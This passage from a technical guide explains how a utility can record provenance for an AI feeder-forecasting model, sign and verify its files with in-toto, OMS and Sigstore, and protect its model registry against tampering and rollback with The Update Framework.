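in-toto, an open-source framework, provides a common form for this kind of evidence. As Kainan and Hershman describe it, an in-toto statement has one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject is the thing that the statement is about, identified by its digest. The predicate type names the kind of claim, so that a program knows which fields to expect, and the predicate holds the claim. For the feeder model, the subject would be the finished weights file and the predicate type would be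 build provenance. The predicate would list the digests of the base model and the training data, the code version, the settings and the start and end times. Version 1 of the statement form is in current use, but in-toto leaves open how much evidence a buyer should demand.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades that evidence. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
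|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance that shows how the producer built the package | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| 2 | Signed provenance that a hosted build platform generates | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

These levels suit a training run if the buyer treats the data and base model as inputs and the weights as the finished package. An engineer who fine-tunes the model on a workstation and writes up the steps by hand can reach Level 1 at best. At Level 2, the platform that ran the job generates the record, so the engineer would have to deceive or break into the platform to falsify it. A level applies to one build and not to its inputs, so a fine-tuning job at Level 3 can still start from a base model with no provenance, or read poisoned data and record its digest correctly.

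Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification restored a Source track that version 1.0 had dropped. The track covers how people create and approve changes to code. A working SLSA draft would add a Build Environment track for detecting tampering with the build environment's core components. SLSA recommends its own provenance format but doesn't require it, so two vendors at the same SLSA level may deliver records with different fields.

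Some research tools combine a list of a model's contents with evidence of how it was made. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes one called AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill of materials while the model trains and includes digests and in-toto statements. Another, Atlas, uses protected areas of a processor to capture a model's history. A utility shouldn't expect most vendors to have such tools yet, but it can ask whether a person or the training platform wrote the record.

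*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which a chain of signed statements covers the training data, the weights, any quantised version, the deployment and each output. Each statement includes the digest of the one before it, so an auditor could start from a single forecast and work back to the training data, checking each signature on the way.

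Sharif submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires within six months unless a new version replaces it. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, expired on 2 October 2026. The draft has one author and is not a standard, so a utility that required compliance with it would be relying on a document that may change or disappear. It also uses a signature method that a large quantum computer could break and leaves the fix to future versions, whereas the NSA guidance already calls for quantum-resistant signatures on training data.

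### Commit to a dataset without revealing it

The draft's chain begins with a Merkle tree, which lets a vendor commit to a dataset without handing it over. For a dataset of four readings, A, B, C and D, the vendor hashes each reading, then hashes the digests of A and B together and those of C and D together. It then hashes those two results into a single value called the root. Changing any reading changes the root, so a vendor that has signed and dated the root can't later swap a reading unnoticed.

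The vendor can prove that reading C belongs to the dataset without showing the utility the other three readings. It sends C, the digest of D, and the combined digest of A and B. The utility hashes C, combines the result with D's digest, combines that with the digest for A and B, and checks that the final result matches the signed root.

Four readings need a proof of two hashes, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. For 1,048,576 records and 32-byte hashes:

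1,048,576 = 2²⁰, so the proof needs 20 hashes, and 20 × 32 = 640 bytes

The proof must also include the record's position, which adds a few bytes. Sending the digest of every record instead would take about 34 megabytes. Two years of quarter-hourly load and solar readings for seven feeders come to 981,120 values, which fit in a tree of this height.

Sharif's draft hashes the bytes of each document unchanged. That may be enough to hide a long report, but not a meter reading, because a load has few possible values. Somebody who knows the feeder and the time can hash every load from 0 to 10,000 kilowatts and see which digest matches, and an ordinary computer would make those 10,001 attempts in a fraction of a second. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and revealing that number only when it reveals the record. This matters even more for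 readings from individual homes, which can show when people are away.

The vendor can use a Merkle tree of this kind to prove that a record is in the dataset, but it has no short way to prove that a record is absent. The tree therefore can't be used to determine whether somebody added a poisoned series to the dataset.

### Keep up with meter and sensor data that changes

A digest works best on a file that doesn't change, but meter data gains new readings every quarter-hour and may be corrected weeks later. One solution is to save a fixed copy of the data for each training run and hash that copy. This is simple and is enough for a model that the vendor trains once, but frequent retraining produces many large, nearly identical copies.

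The utility can instead record the stream in batches. Seven feeders with two series each produce 1,344 readings a day. At the end of the day, the utility builds a Merkle tree over them and signs an entry containing the root and the digest of the previous day's entry. It adds corrections as new records and keeps the old ones. If the utility estimated a feeder's load on 12 January at 2.9 megawatts and received the true value of 3.2 on the 20th, the database keeps both values with their dates. The training record then needs to include only the last daily entry used and a rule, such as "take the latest value received by 3 March". Anyone with access can use these to rebuild the dataset.

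The NSA guidance recommends much the same, storing each lasting change as a new entry with a note of what changed. It also accepts that organisations may have to delete old material. Nobody can rebuild a deleted dataset from its digest, so the utility should keep training data for at least as long as it runs the model.

*Attestream* (Oda, 2026) extends this approach to data that a supplier sells in regular deliveries. The supplier registers a digest of each delivery, and the buyer signs for its copy. When the buyer retrains a model, it registers the new model's digest with links to the delivery it used and to the previous model. Anyone with access can then trace a model back through its ancestors. In a prototype on a local test blockchain, Oda traced 100 generations in under 50 milliseconds. The method does not depend on a blockchain, and Oda suggests an audited database as an alternative.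 No one has tried the method with a working data stream.

A utility would want Attestream's linked records but not some of its other features. Attestream suspends deliveries if the buyer fails to report a new model within an agreed time, such as a day, and a late report does not restart them. This protects the seller from supplying idle customers, but one crashed reporting job could cut off a weather feed that the forecast needs every afternoon. Attestream also alters each buyer's copy slightly so that the seller can trace leaks. In Oda's tests on tables, the alteration moved map coordinates by about 55 metres, but it could change the measurements instead. A buyer of such data should ask how large the changes are, since the file already contains them when the buyer computes its first digest.

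### A complete record for the feeder forecast

The table shows a short record for the running example. All the details are invented, and each digest is cut to its first eight characters.

| Item | Entry | Identifier | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter data | Load and solar output for seven feeders, 1 March 2024 to 28 February 2026, quarter-hourly in UTC; 981,120 readings, of which 212 are estimates; extracted 3 March 2026 | Merkle root 9c41e07b | Utility's metering department |
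| Weather data | Archived day-ahead forecasts of temperature and cloud for the same period; received 4 March 2026 | Digest 51e7a2d8 | Weather service for the content, vendor for receipt |
| Cleaning | 1,906 missing readings filled by interpolation, no gap longer than an hour; no readings deleted | Code commit 7d20f6c3; digest of output b86a194e | Vendor's data engineer |
| Base model | Public forecasting model, downloaded from a hub on 9 March 2026 | Hub revision e03f5b71; digest 2fa98c60 | Vendor, for the download only |
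| Base model's training data | Publisher names 41 public collections and gives no digests or dates | Unknown | Nobody |
| Training code | Two engineers reviewed every change | Code commit c5b8037d | Vendor's lead engineer |
| Software environment | Container image; driver version and server type listed in the platform's log | Image digest 88d1f42a | Training platform |
| Training settings | All weights retrained; 12 passes; learning rate 0.0001; random seed 17 | Digest of settings file 40cb9e15 | Training platform |
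| Trained weights | Full precision; finished 16 March 2026 | Digest 6be2d709 | Training platform |
| Delivered artifact | 8-bit weights, configuration, preprocessing code and metadata | Digest of the whole bundle f19b63ae | Vendor |
| Evaluation | April 2026, 2,880 quarter-hours per series; average absolute error 0.19 megawatts for load and 0.23 for solar | Digest of test data and results a7740c5d | Utility's forecasting team |
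| Approval | Advice to planners only, no direct control of equipment; 12 May 2026, review due in 12 months | Applies to bundle f19b63ae | Utility's operations manager |

It is better for each party to sign a separate statement about what it did. If the vendor signed a single document for everything, it would be vouching for the utility's meter readings and the base model's history. The metering department's statement has the meter data as its subject, the platform's has the trained weights, and the evaluation and approval statements both have the delivered bundle. Matching digests link the statements. The conversion from full-precision to 8-bit weights needs its own statement because the two files have different digests.

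The row marked "unknown" should stay in the record. The G7 guidelines tell authors to write "unknown" when they lack a version number or can't obtain the file to hash it, and the same rule makes sense for data. The utility then knows that somebody looked for the information, whereas an empty field might have been forgotten.

### How records fail

Far more of the table would be blank for most published models. Erfan and colleagues took a snapshot of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used an open-source tool from OWASP, a software-security organisation, to generate a CycloneDX bill of materials for each model from the information its publisher had posted. The average bill scored 54.3 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7.

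| Information in the bill | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a version-control repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

Every bill had the fields that CycloneDX requires, such as a format version and serial number, so all of them would have passed an automatic format check. Nearly every bill also had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe because model cards exist partly to provide one, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect the results. About 84% of the models generate text, so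 the figures are only a rough guide to forecasting models. The figures also cover only public pages, not the records that vendors keep for paying customers.

The figure for datasets matters most to the utility. About three in five models named no dataset, and a vendor that fine-tunes one of those models can't fill the gap, however careful its own work is. Models that do name a dataset may give only its title. The NSA guidance says that developers of a base model should be able to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, and it urges caution with models that lack such assurances. A developer that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly certify this, so the utility should also ask what the developer checked and how. The vendor may do better to choose a base model with a documented history, even if it forecasts slightly worse.

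Records can also start too late. If somebody alters readings in the metering system on Monday and the utility extracts and hashes them on Tuesday, the altered data will pass every later integrity check. Hashing the readings closer to the meter leaves less time to alter them undetected. The utility can also compare the data with an independent measurement. If the customer meters on a feeder add up to 2.6 megawatts while the substation measures 3.2 megawatts flowing into it, ordinary line losses are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly a fifth. The cause might be a broken meter or an unmetered load, such as street lighting, but the utility should find out before it trains a model on the data.

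Signatures don't stop people from signing false statements. Sharif's sample record for training data has a field stating that all the material is licensed and another stating that a screening for poison flagged zero documents. A vendor can fill in both without doing either check, and the signature will still be valid. Kainan and Hershman point out that a signature also doesn't show that the vendor included every relevant fact. Oda concedes that a buyer in Attestream can register a meaningless digest as its latest "model" for the price of a transaction fee. If the statement about the weights in Sharif's chain includes the digest of the statement about the data, the signer has claimed a connection, but the training run may never have read that data. A record that the training platform generates is harder to fake, and if a signed statement is false, the utility at least knows whom to hold responsible.

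Some vendors will refuse to disclose their data, and they may have good reason to. A company that has trained on the meter readings of ten utilities, for example, can't show one customer's records to another. It could still give a utility a signed Merkle root and agree to spot checks, in which the utility picks positions at random and the vendor reveals those readings with their proofs. If 1% of the readings were bad, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. With only 250 bad readings in a million, that chance would fall to about 7%, and the utility would still have to recognise the bad reading. Spot checks are therefore better at detecting sloppy data than deliberate poisoning.

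An independent auditor, bound to secrecy, could examine the whole dataset and recompute the root to confirm that it matches the one the vendor signed. The vendor is most likely to agree to this before the utility signs the contract. If the vendor also refuses an audit, the entry for training data should read "withheld by vendor", with the date of the request, and the utility should treat the model's history as unverifiable.

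## Sign the model files and verify the signatures

A provenance record identifies a model by its digest, so it helps the utility only if the files about to run have that digest and the right party has vouched for it. Someone checking by hand would have to check each of the feeder model's several files whenever the vendor sends a new version or a copy moves to another computer. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a file format that lets software do this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with companies including Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer.

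### From model files to a signed bundle

The signing software first computes a digest for every file in the model's folder. It can hash several files at once, and it can cut a very large file into pieces, called shards, and hash each piece separately. It then writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest. The feeder model's manifest might look like this, with invented digests cut to eight characters:

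| Path | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| weights.bin | 3d7b10fe |
| config.json | c0419e6a |
| preprocess.py | 75e2bb08 |
| metadata.json | 1af6d353 |

The manifest is an in-toto statement with each file as a subject. A training platform can use the same format for its evidence. Hashing the whole manifest gives a single root digest, which other documents can use to refer to the complete model. In the feeder model's record, that digest is f19b63ae.

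The software signs the manifest and places the manifest and its signature in an envelope, in a simple format called DSSE. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the envelope avoids the need for separate manifest and signature files. An outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate or public key. The result is one small file that sits beside the model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues point out in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that recipients can verify a model this way without modifying or repackaging it.

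When the model arrives, the utility's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the digests with those in the manifest. If somebody has changed the spread in config.json from 0.8 to 0.4, that file's digest no longer matches and verification fails.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), tells recipients to check the signer's identity against their own deployment policy before they verify anything else. The policy can also include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens the file.

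Signing one manifest is safer than signing each file separately. Suppose the vendor retrains the model and the spread in the configuration changes from 0.8 to 1.1. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine the new weights with the old configuration and both signatures would pass. For a model output of 1.5, the utility would get a forecast of 4.4 megawatts instead of the correct 3.2 + 1.1 × 1.5 = 4.85 megawatts.

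CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because a malicious insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. It also sees value in a second signature at publication. In the example, the training platform can sign the full-precision weights on 16 March, and the vendor can sign the finished 8-bit bundle before delivery. The utility needs the vendor's signature because it covers the files the utility will run.

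OMS doesn't yet combine the signature with the rest of the provenance record. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main signing tool, describes plans to add model-card information to the signed statement. For now, the vendor has to deliver its statements about data and training separately and link them to the bundle by digest.

### Three ways to hold signing authority

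Anyone who can sign as the vendor can get a file past the utility's checks, so the vendor has to decide which people or systems can sign.

The vendor can keep a long-lived private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and is designed never to release the key. The utility needs only the matching public key. The module makes the private key hard to copy, but an intruder on the vendor's signing computer might still get the device to sign a tampered model. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's build process, and the company then signed the result. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak, but it is a better example of an intruder getting tampered code signed.

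A vendor can also run its own certificate authority, which issues certificates to individual engineers or build systems. Each certificate ties a public key to a name and has an expiry date. The utility installs the authority's root certificate to check these certificates. If an engineer leaves, the vendor can revoke that engineer's certificate without replacing anyone else's. However, someone has to run the authority for as long as customers rely on it, and a thief who steals its root key can issue certificates in any name.

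Sigstore avoids long-lived signing keys, so the vendor doesn't have to guard a key for years. The engineer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated training job proves its identity in a similar way. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore recommends this method as the default, but anyone who takes over the engineer's account can sign as the engineer.

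| | Key in a hardware module | Organisation's own certificates | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the utility needs to verify | The public key | The root certificate and the signer's name | The signer's identity, the identity provider and Sigstore's root keys |
| What an attacker must control | The module or the computer that uses it | A certified key or the authority | The signer's account |
| Internet needed to sign | No | No | Yes, unless the organisation runs a private instance |
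| Main problem over decades | No built-in expiry or revocation | Expired certificates and outdated revocation lists | Changes to the root keys |

### What a transparency log adds and reveals

Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a shared list that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed. The bundle includes a short Merkle tree proof that its entry is in the log. The utility can verify the model long after the certificate has expired, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

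The log also makes misuse visible. If somebody takes over the vendor's account and signs a tampered model, the signing event must appear in the log or verification will fail. A vendor that watches the log for its own identity would see a signing it didn't make. A rogue insider can still release a model in the company's name, and the utility might install it before anyone notices the entry, so Sigstore slightly overstates the log's protection when it describes it as a way to stop such releases. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log, and was developing a tool for this when it released version 1.1.1 in October 2025.

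A public log reveals who signed something and when, though not the weights. The signer's identity may be an engineer's email address. For a job that runs on GitHub's automation service, it includes the organisation, the repository, the workflow file and the branch. A vendor that names its repositories after its customers would tell everyone which utilities it serves and how often it updates their models. An attacker could use this to write a convincing fake email from the vendor.

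The vendor can avoid the disclosure by running a private Sigstore instance with its own certificate authority and log, which the signing tool supports. However, fewer people can watch a private log. Whoever runs it could also rewrite its history, unless customers keep copies of its earlier signed states for comparison.

### Isolated networks and equipment that lasts for decades

Many control networks have no internet connection, but a utility can still check a signature made with a hardware key or an organisation's certificate using only files it already has. A Sigstore bundle includes its own certificate and proof of logging, so an isolated computer can in principle check it against a saved copy of Sigstore's root keys. Somebody has to bring in a new copy whenever those keys change. Signing through Sigstore requires a live connection to its certificate authority and log, so a utility that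 wants to sign models inside the control network needs a private Sigstore instance, a hardware key or an organisation's certificate.

The utility could reasonably use two signatures. When the files arrive, a server outside the control network, with access to current revocation information, checks the vendor's signature. After the operations manager approves the forecast on 12 May, the utility signs the same manifest with a key in its own hardware module. Computers on the control network then need only the utility's public key to verify the files, and nobody has to reconfigure them if the vendor changes its signing method. The utility's key becomes a more attractive target, so no employee should be able to use it alone.

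Another problem is that a field controller can stay in service for 20 years or more, while the utility might retrain the forecast every year. Each signature needs to last only as long as its model, but the controller has to keep verifying new models with the keys and algorithms its maker installed, unless somebody can update them.

A signing certificate can expire while the model is still in use. If the controller rejects every expired certificate, a model that has worked for months may fail to load after a routine restart. If it ignores expiry dates, a thief can sign new models with a stolen key whose certificate expired years ago. The usual solution is a trusted timestamp, a signed statement from a separate service that the signature existed at a certain time. The controller can then accept signatures made before the certificate expired and reject later ones. Sigstore's log can provide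 such a time.

Revocation is harder to manage without a connection because an isolated controller can't download the latest list of revoked certificates. Somebody must carry the list in, perhaps with each new model. A bare public key has no such list, so if a thief steals the private key, the utility has to remove the public key from every computer that trusts it. Every model signed with that key then stops verifying, including the good ones. A utility that kept the digests of models it verified before the theft can sign those models again with a new key.

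Sigstore certificates expire so quickly that there is little to revoke. But if an attacker controlled an engineer's account from 3 to 5 June, anything the attacker signed would still verify years later. The utility would need its own rule to reject models signed under that identity on those dates.

The algorithms will also become less secure over time. The hardware-module option in version 1.1.1 of the signing tool accepts only NIST P-256, P-384 and P-521 keys. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one for all three types and forge signatures. SHA-256 digests would hold up much better, so the signature is the part to replace first.

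The US standards institute NIST published standards for two post-quantum replacements, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. Their signatures are larger, at 3,309 bytes for middle-strength ML-DSA compared with 64 for P-256, but still tiny next to a model file. The larger obstacle may be old controllers that have no software to verify the new signatures.

A utility that buys controllers now should ask whether it can later change both the trusted keys and the signature algorithm. It should make that change before anyone can break the old algorithm, because an attacker who can forge the old signatures could also forge the update. In the meantime, the vendor can supply two signature files with each model, one for the old algorithm and one for the new, because neither file alters the model.

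### What it costs to hash a model

The utility should ideally verify a model at every load. CoSAI recommends one check right after download and another just before a program reads the model into memory. *Sentry* supports frequent checks by citing an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The time these checks take depends almost entirely on hashing. In *Sentry*'s tests, signing a single digest on a graphics processor (GPU) took about 9 milliseconds.

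The largest model in those tests was GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model of 8.6 gigabytes. Hashing it on an ordinary processor (CPU) took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. *Sentry* moves the work to the GPU, which hashes many parts of the model at once. The tests compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card with a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX CPU. The fastest GPU method was generally 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU.

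The largest gain was for SHA-3, a less common hash function. The gain was smaller with SHA-256, from 1.1 to 30 times across the methods tested, partly because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the gain reached 52 times for GPT2-XL.

The comparison probably overstates the GPU's advantage, because the CPU program hashed the bytes in sequence and would have left most of its 64 cores idle. Hashing a large file in shards would be faster on the CPU too. *Sentry* hashes only the weights in the GPU's memory, so the utility would have to check the configuration and preprocessing code separately.

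*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, considers much larger models. It describes hashing code for Intel's Xe graphics processors and estimates that a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes to verify on a CPU but only seconds on a GPU. These are not timings on a particular machine, and the CPU figure doesn't quite match the paper's other estimate, that a CPU would take 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second, or roughly 36 to 72 seconds for 100 gigabytes. Moving a model of that size to the GPU would alone take about three seconds at the paper's figure of 32 gigabytes a second for the connection.

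Hashing should be fast enough for the utility. If the feeder model has 200 million weights of 8 bits each, its weights file is 200 megabytes. Hashing it would take 0.6 seconds even at the slowest CPU rate in *Sentry*, about 330 megabytes a second, so the utility can hash the file every afternoon before it runs the forecast.

The Intel paper's stronger argument for using the GPU is that if a CPU checks the model and a GPU then runs it, an attacker may be able to change the model in between. For a small model, the utility can reduce this risk without special hardware by having its software read each file into memory once, then hash and load that same copy. Later changes to the file on disk then have no effect.

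### How far publishers have adopted signing

According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, by the chip company NVIDIA, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog with OMS since March 2025, and the catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA says this made the catalogue the first major model hub to sign the models it hosts.

The badge gives a buyer only limited evidence of a model's origin. One of NVIDIA's examples is a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 language model. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so the signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy but provides no evidence from Meta about how the model was trained.

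A customer downloads the model, its signature file and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the open-source tool. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the customer gets the certificate from the same online service that provides the model. An attacker who took over that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and verification would still succeed. The utility should confirm the certificate by another route, such as a phone call to a known contact, and then keep its own copy. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the verification tool itself, since a fake tool could report any signature as valid.

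IBM signs models in its Granite family through Sigstore, but it calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break existing uses. The signing tool's developers labelled version 1.1.1 as alpha software, so a utility should keep the exact version it tested and test any update before relying on it.

Developers are building other software to work with the format. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a component that validates models in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. But a publisher has to sign a model before anyone can verify it, and the public base model that the example vendor wants may be unsigned. The vendor's own signature can't replace the publisher's, but the vendor can ask the publisher to confirm the file's digest.

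### How verification goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to accept any valid signature, since anyone with a Google account can create one for a model through Sigstore. The utility has to specify whose signature it expects and which identity provider must confirm the signer's identity. IBM's verification command names the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. Sigstore's tool has no default verification settings because, according to its documentation, no sensible ones exist.

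The rule can still be too broad. If the utility accepts everything signed by the vendor's organisation, a trainee's experiment on a test branch might pass. It is safer to accept only files signed by the vendor's release workflow running on its main branch. Accepting every certificate from the vendor's certificate authority can also be too broad, because the authority may issue certificates to people who don't work on the feeder model.

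A subtler mistake is to accept an old version. Suppose the vendor trained version 1 when a feeder had 2 megawatts of rooftop solar and version 2 after it had 5 megawatts. An attacker who can write to the utility's storage replaces version 2 with version 1 and its original signature file. The signer is correct and every digest matches, but the old model's midday solar forecasts are far too low.

CoSAI says that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model. That is true if the recipient verifies the signature properly, but the distributor can still supply an old release. The utility can prevent this by comparing the root digest with the one it approved, in this case f19b63ae, or by configuring the registry to require permission before reverting to an earlier version.

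Publishers make their own mistake when they sign the weights but leave out templates, configuration or code. In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reported that attackers can then tamper with the unsigned files while the signature on the weights stays valid. The paper notes that signing the whole release blocks its attack, because changing any file breaks the signature. To complement signing, it proposes software that stops the code around a model from running unless that code matches a trusted digest. The paper tested language models and models that combine text with images, but the reasoning applies equally to config.json and preprocess.py in the feeder model.

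The utility can reopen the same gap by accident. The signing tool lets users choose paths to ignore, and by default it skips files from the version-control program Git, which do not affect the model. Suppose an engineer at the utility fixes a small bug in preprocess.py. Verification fails the next afternoon, as it should, and the engineer adds the file to the ignored paths so that the forecast can run. Anybody with access to that computer can then change the preprocessing code without causing verification to fail. The engineer should instead ask the vendor for a new signed release or, if the forecast is needed sooner, have the utility test the corrected bundle and sign it under its own name.

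## Protect the registry against tampering

After a few retrainings, the utility will have several versions of the feeder model, all correctly signed, and its model registry determines which one the forecasting server downloads. A registry typically has three parts: a store for the model files, a database with a record of each version, and a web service through which people and programs upload, approve and download models. An intruder who can write to any of the three may be able to change the forecast.

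A record can carry labels, such as "testing" or "production", which staff move from version to version. If the server downloads whichever version is labeled "production", an attacker can bring back the outdated version 1 just by moving the label. Version 1 was trained when the feeder had 2 megawatts of rooftop solar instead of 5, so on a bright day with the panels at 70% of capacity, the noon forecast would drop from about 3.5 megawatts to 1.4.

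Other small entries are just as sensitive.

| Registry entry | Correct value for the feeder model | Result of a malicious change |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the files | Folder that holds bundle f19b63ae | The server receives other files under the same version number |
| Label | "Production" on version 2 | An outdated or experimental version runs |
| Approval status | Version 2 approved, version 3 rejected | A version that failed its tests goes live |
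| Permitted use | Advice to planners only | Somebody connects the forecast to a battery |
| Access rights | Vendor may upload but not approve | The attacker's later changes look authorised |

Checking the vendor's signature would probably expose the wrong files but not the other four changes, because the vendor also signed the old version and the rejected one.

### From upload to download

The vendor's release job needs a credential to upload a new version. A thief who copies a permanent password can upload models until somebody notices. A credential that expires after 15 minutes and only lets the job add files for this one model is safer. Techzine reported that Hugging Face urged customers to replace their keys and recommended more narrowly limited ones after a 2024 break-in at Spaces, its service for hosting applications. Short-lived credentials don't help much if the intruder controls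 the release job itself, since the job can request a new one at any time.

The upload should go into quarantine, a separate store that no operational computer can read. Otherwise, an automated job might pick up the new version before anyone has examined it. When the files arrive, software hashes each one and checks the vendor's signature. A scanner then looks for malicious code on a machine that has no internet access and holds no passwords useful to an attacker.

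Testing comes next, and takes 30 days for the feeder model. An attacker could let the good model pass and then replace it. Write-once storage prevents this because nobody, not even an administrator, can overwrite or delete a file until a set date. A correction goes in as a new version. The storage costs little for a model this size, since a 200-megabyte bundle every week adds up to 10.4 gigabytes a year. The test report should also identify the bundle by digest, so that nobody can later present it as a report on another version.

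Promotion is the approval step that moves a version into operational use, and a dishonest or careless employee could misuse it. The account that uploads a model should therefore not be able to approve it, and promotion should require two people. Both should sign a statement containing the bundle's digest and the permitted use. They should take the digest from the test report, not the registry's web page, because an intruder who controls the registry could display one digest and promote another.

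A server that downloads a model by its label can get the wrong model if someone has moved the label to a different bundle. Requesting bundle f19b63ae by its digest avoids this, but then someone has to edit the server's settings after every retraining, and a utility with 50 servers will be tempted to go back to labels. A signed list that links the model's name to its current digest is easier to maintain, but it is secure only if an attacker can't replace it with an older list.

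### Logs and offline copies

The registry should log every upload, approval, label change and change of access rights, along with the responsible account and the digest involved. Each entry should include the digest of the previous entry, as in the daily meter records, and the registry should send its latest digest to a separate system, perhaps every hour. Staff could then detect whether an intruder had rewritten the history by comparing the log with the digests stored on that system. Somebody also has to watch the log, because it doesn't prevent malicious changes. An alert on any label change that lacks two approvals would be a good start.

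The utility should also keep offline backups of the registry, on disks or tapes with no network connection, so that an intruder can't reach them remotely. These should include the provenance records, approvals and public keys as well as the model files, because weights are hard to use after an incident without their history. The utility should keep backups from several dates. If an attacker changed the registry in March and nobody noticed until June, the April and May backups would contain the change. Staff can use signed digests to work out which copy is still good before they restore it.

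### How The Update Framework rejects old versions

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for distributing software updates securely. Work on it began in late 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. TUF works with any kind of file, so the utility can use it to distribute model bundles.

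TUF divides signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and a minimum number of them that must sign, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* calls a signature threshold. The specification lets users choose the numbers, and the last column gives one possible choice for the utility.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Trusted keys and thresholds for every role | Three of five keys, offline; expires after a year |
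| Targets | Digest and size of each approved model | Two of three keys, offline; expires after three months |
| Snapshot | Current version number of the targets file | One key, offline; expires after a month |
| Timestamp | Version number and digest of the snapshot file | One key, online; expires after a day |

Each afternoon, the server looks for new root keys and then downloads the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order. At each step, it checks the signatures, the version number and the expiry date. It downloads the model only after these checks, then compares the model's digest with the one in the targets file. The order also prevents an attacker from combining files that never belonged together, because the timestamp file identifies the current snapshot file, which in turn identifies the current targets file.

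Suppose version 7 of the targets file lists bundle f19b63ae, and version 8 lists a retrained model. An attacker who controls the registry offers version 7 again. The server has already accepted version 8, so it rejects the older file and reports a possible rollback attack.

A server that hasn't yet received version 8 can't detect the replay from the version number, since 7 is the newest it has. But the attacker can replay Monday's timestamp file only until it expires on Tuesday, when the server reports a possible freeze attack. A thief with the timestamp key could sign fresh timestamps for the old snapshot and keep the server on version 7 for up to a month, until the snapshot expires. The thief still couldn't get a new model accepted, which is why TUF allows this key to be kept online.

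The thief could also sign a timestamp file with an enormous version number, so that every later genuine file looked old. To recover, the root role issues a new timestamp key, and each server deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot files.

The version numbers apply to the signed lists, not the models, so the utility can still deliberately return to an older model. If the retrained model forecasts badly, the approvers sign version 9 of the targets file, which lists f19b63ae again.

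Expiry dates are harder to use on isolated control networks. If somebody carries files in once a week, a timestamp that expires after one day will nearly always be out of date. A ten-day timestamp would work, but an attacker could then hide a new version for up to ten days. TUF reports an expired file and leaves the response to the operator. A sensible response would be to refuse new models, keep running the approved one and alert somebody, because a late delivery shouldn't leave the control room without a forecast. The server's clock also needs protection, since turning it back makes expired files look valid.

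Uptane, a standard for updating software in vehicles, uses the same four roles. Vehicles have small computers that stay in service for years, much like a utility's field controllers.

### Approve with two keys out of three

Suppose the operations manager holds approval key A, the head of forecasting key B and a security engineer key C. The targets file needs signatures from any two of them. A thief who has copied key B and taken over the registry uploads a tampered bundle, puts its digest in version 9 of the targets file, and signs the file with B. The server discards the file because it has only one valid signature. Signing twice with B doesn't help, because TUF counts only one signature per key.

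The two remaining approvers can carry on working while they replace the stolen key:

1. The security team creates key D on a clean device for the head of forecasting.
2. Three of the five root key holders sign a new root file that lists A, C and D as the approval keys.
3. The operations manager and the security engineer sign the genuine list of models again with A and C, because an old signature from B no longer counts.
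4. Each server downloads the new root file, checks it against the root keys it already trusts, and stops accepting B.

Replacing root keys takes more care because enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must sign the new root file. If someone steals enough root keys to meet the signing threshold, TUF's specification advises users to assume that malware is already on their machines and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

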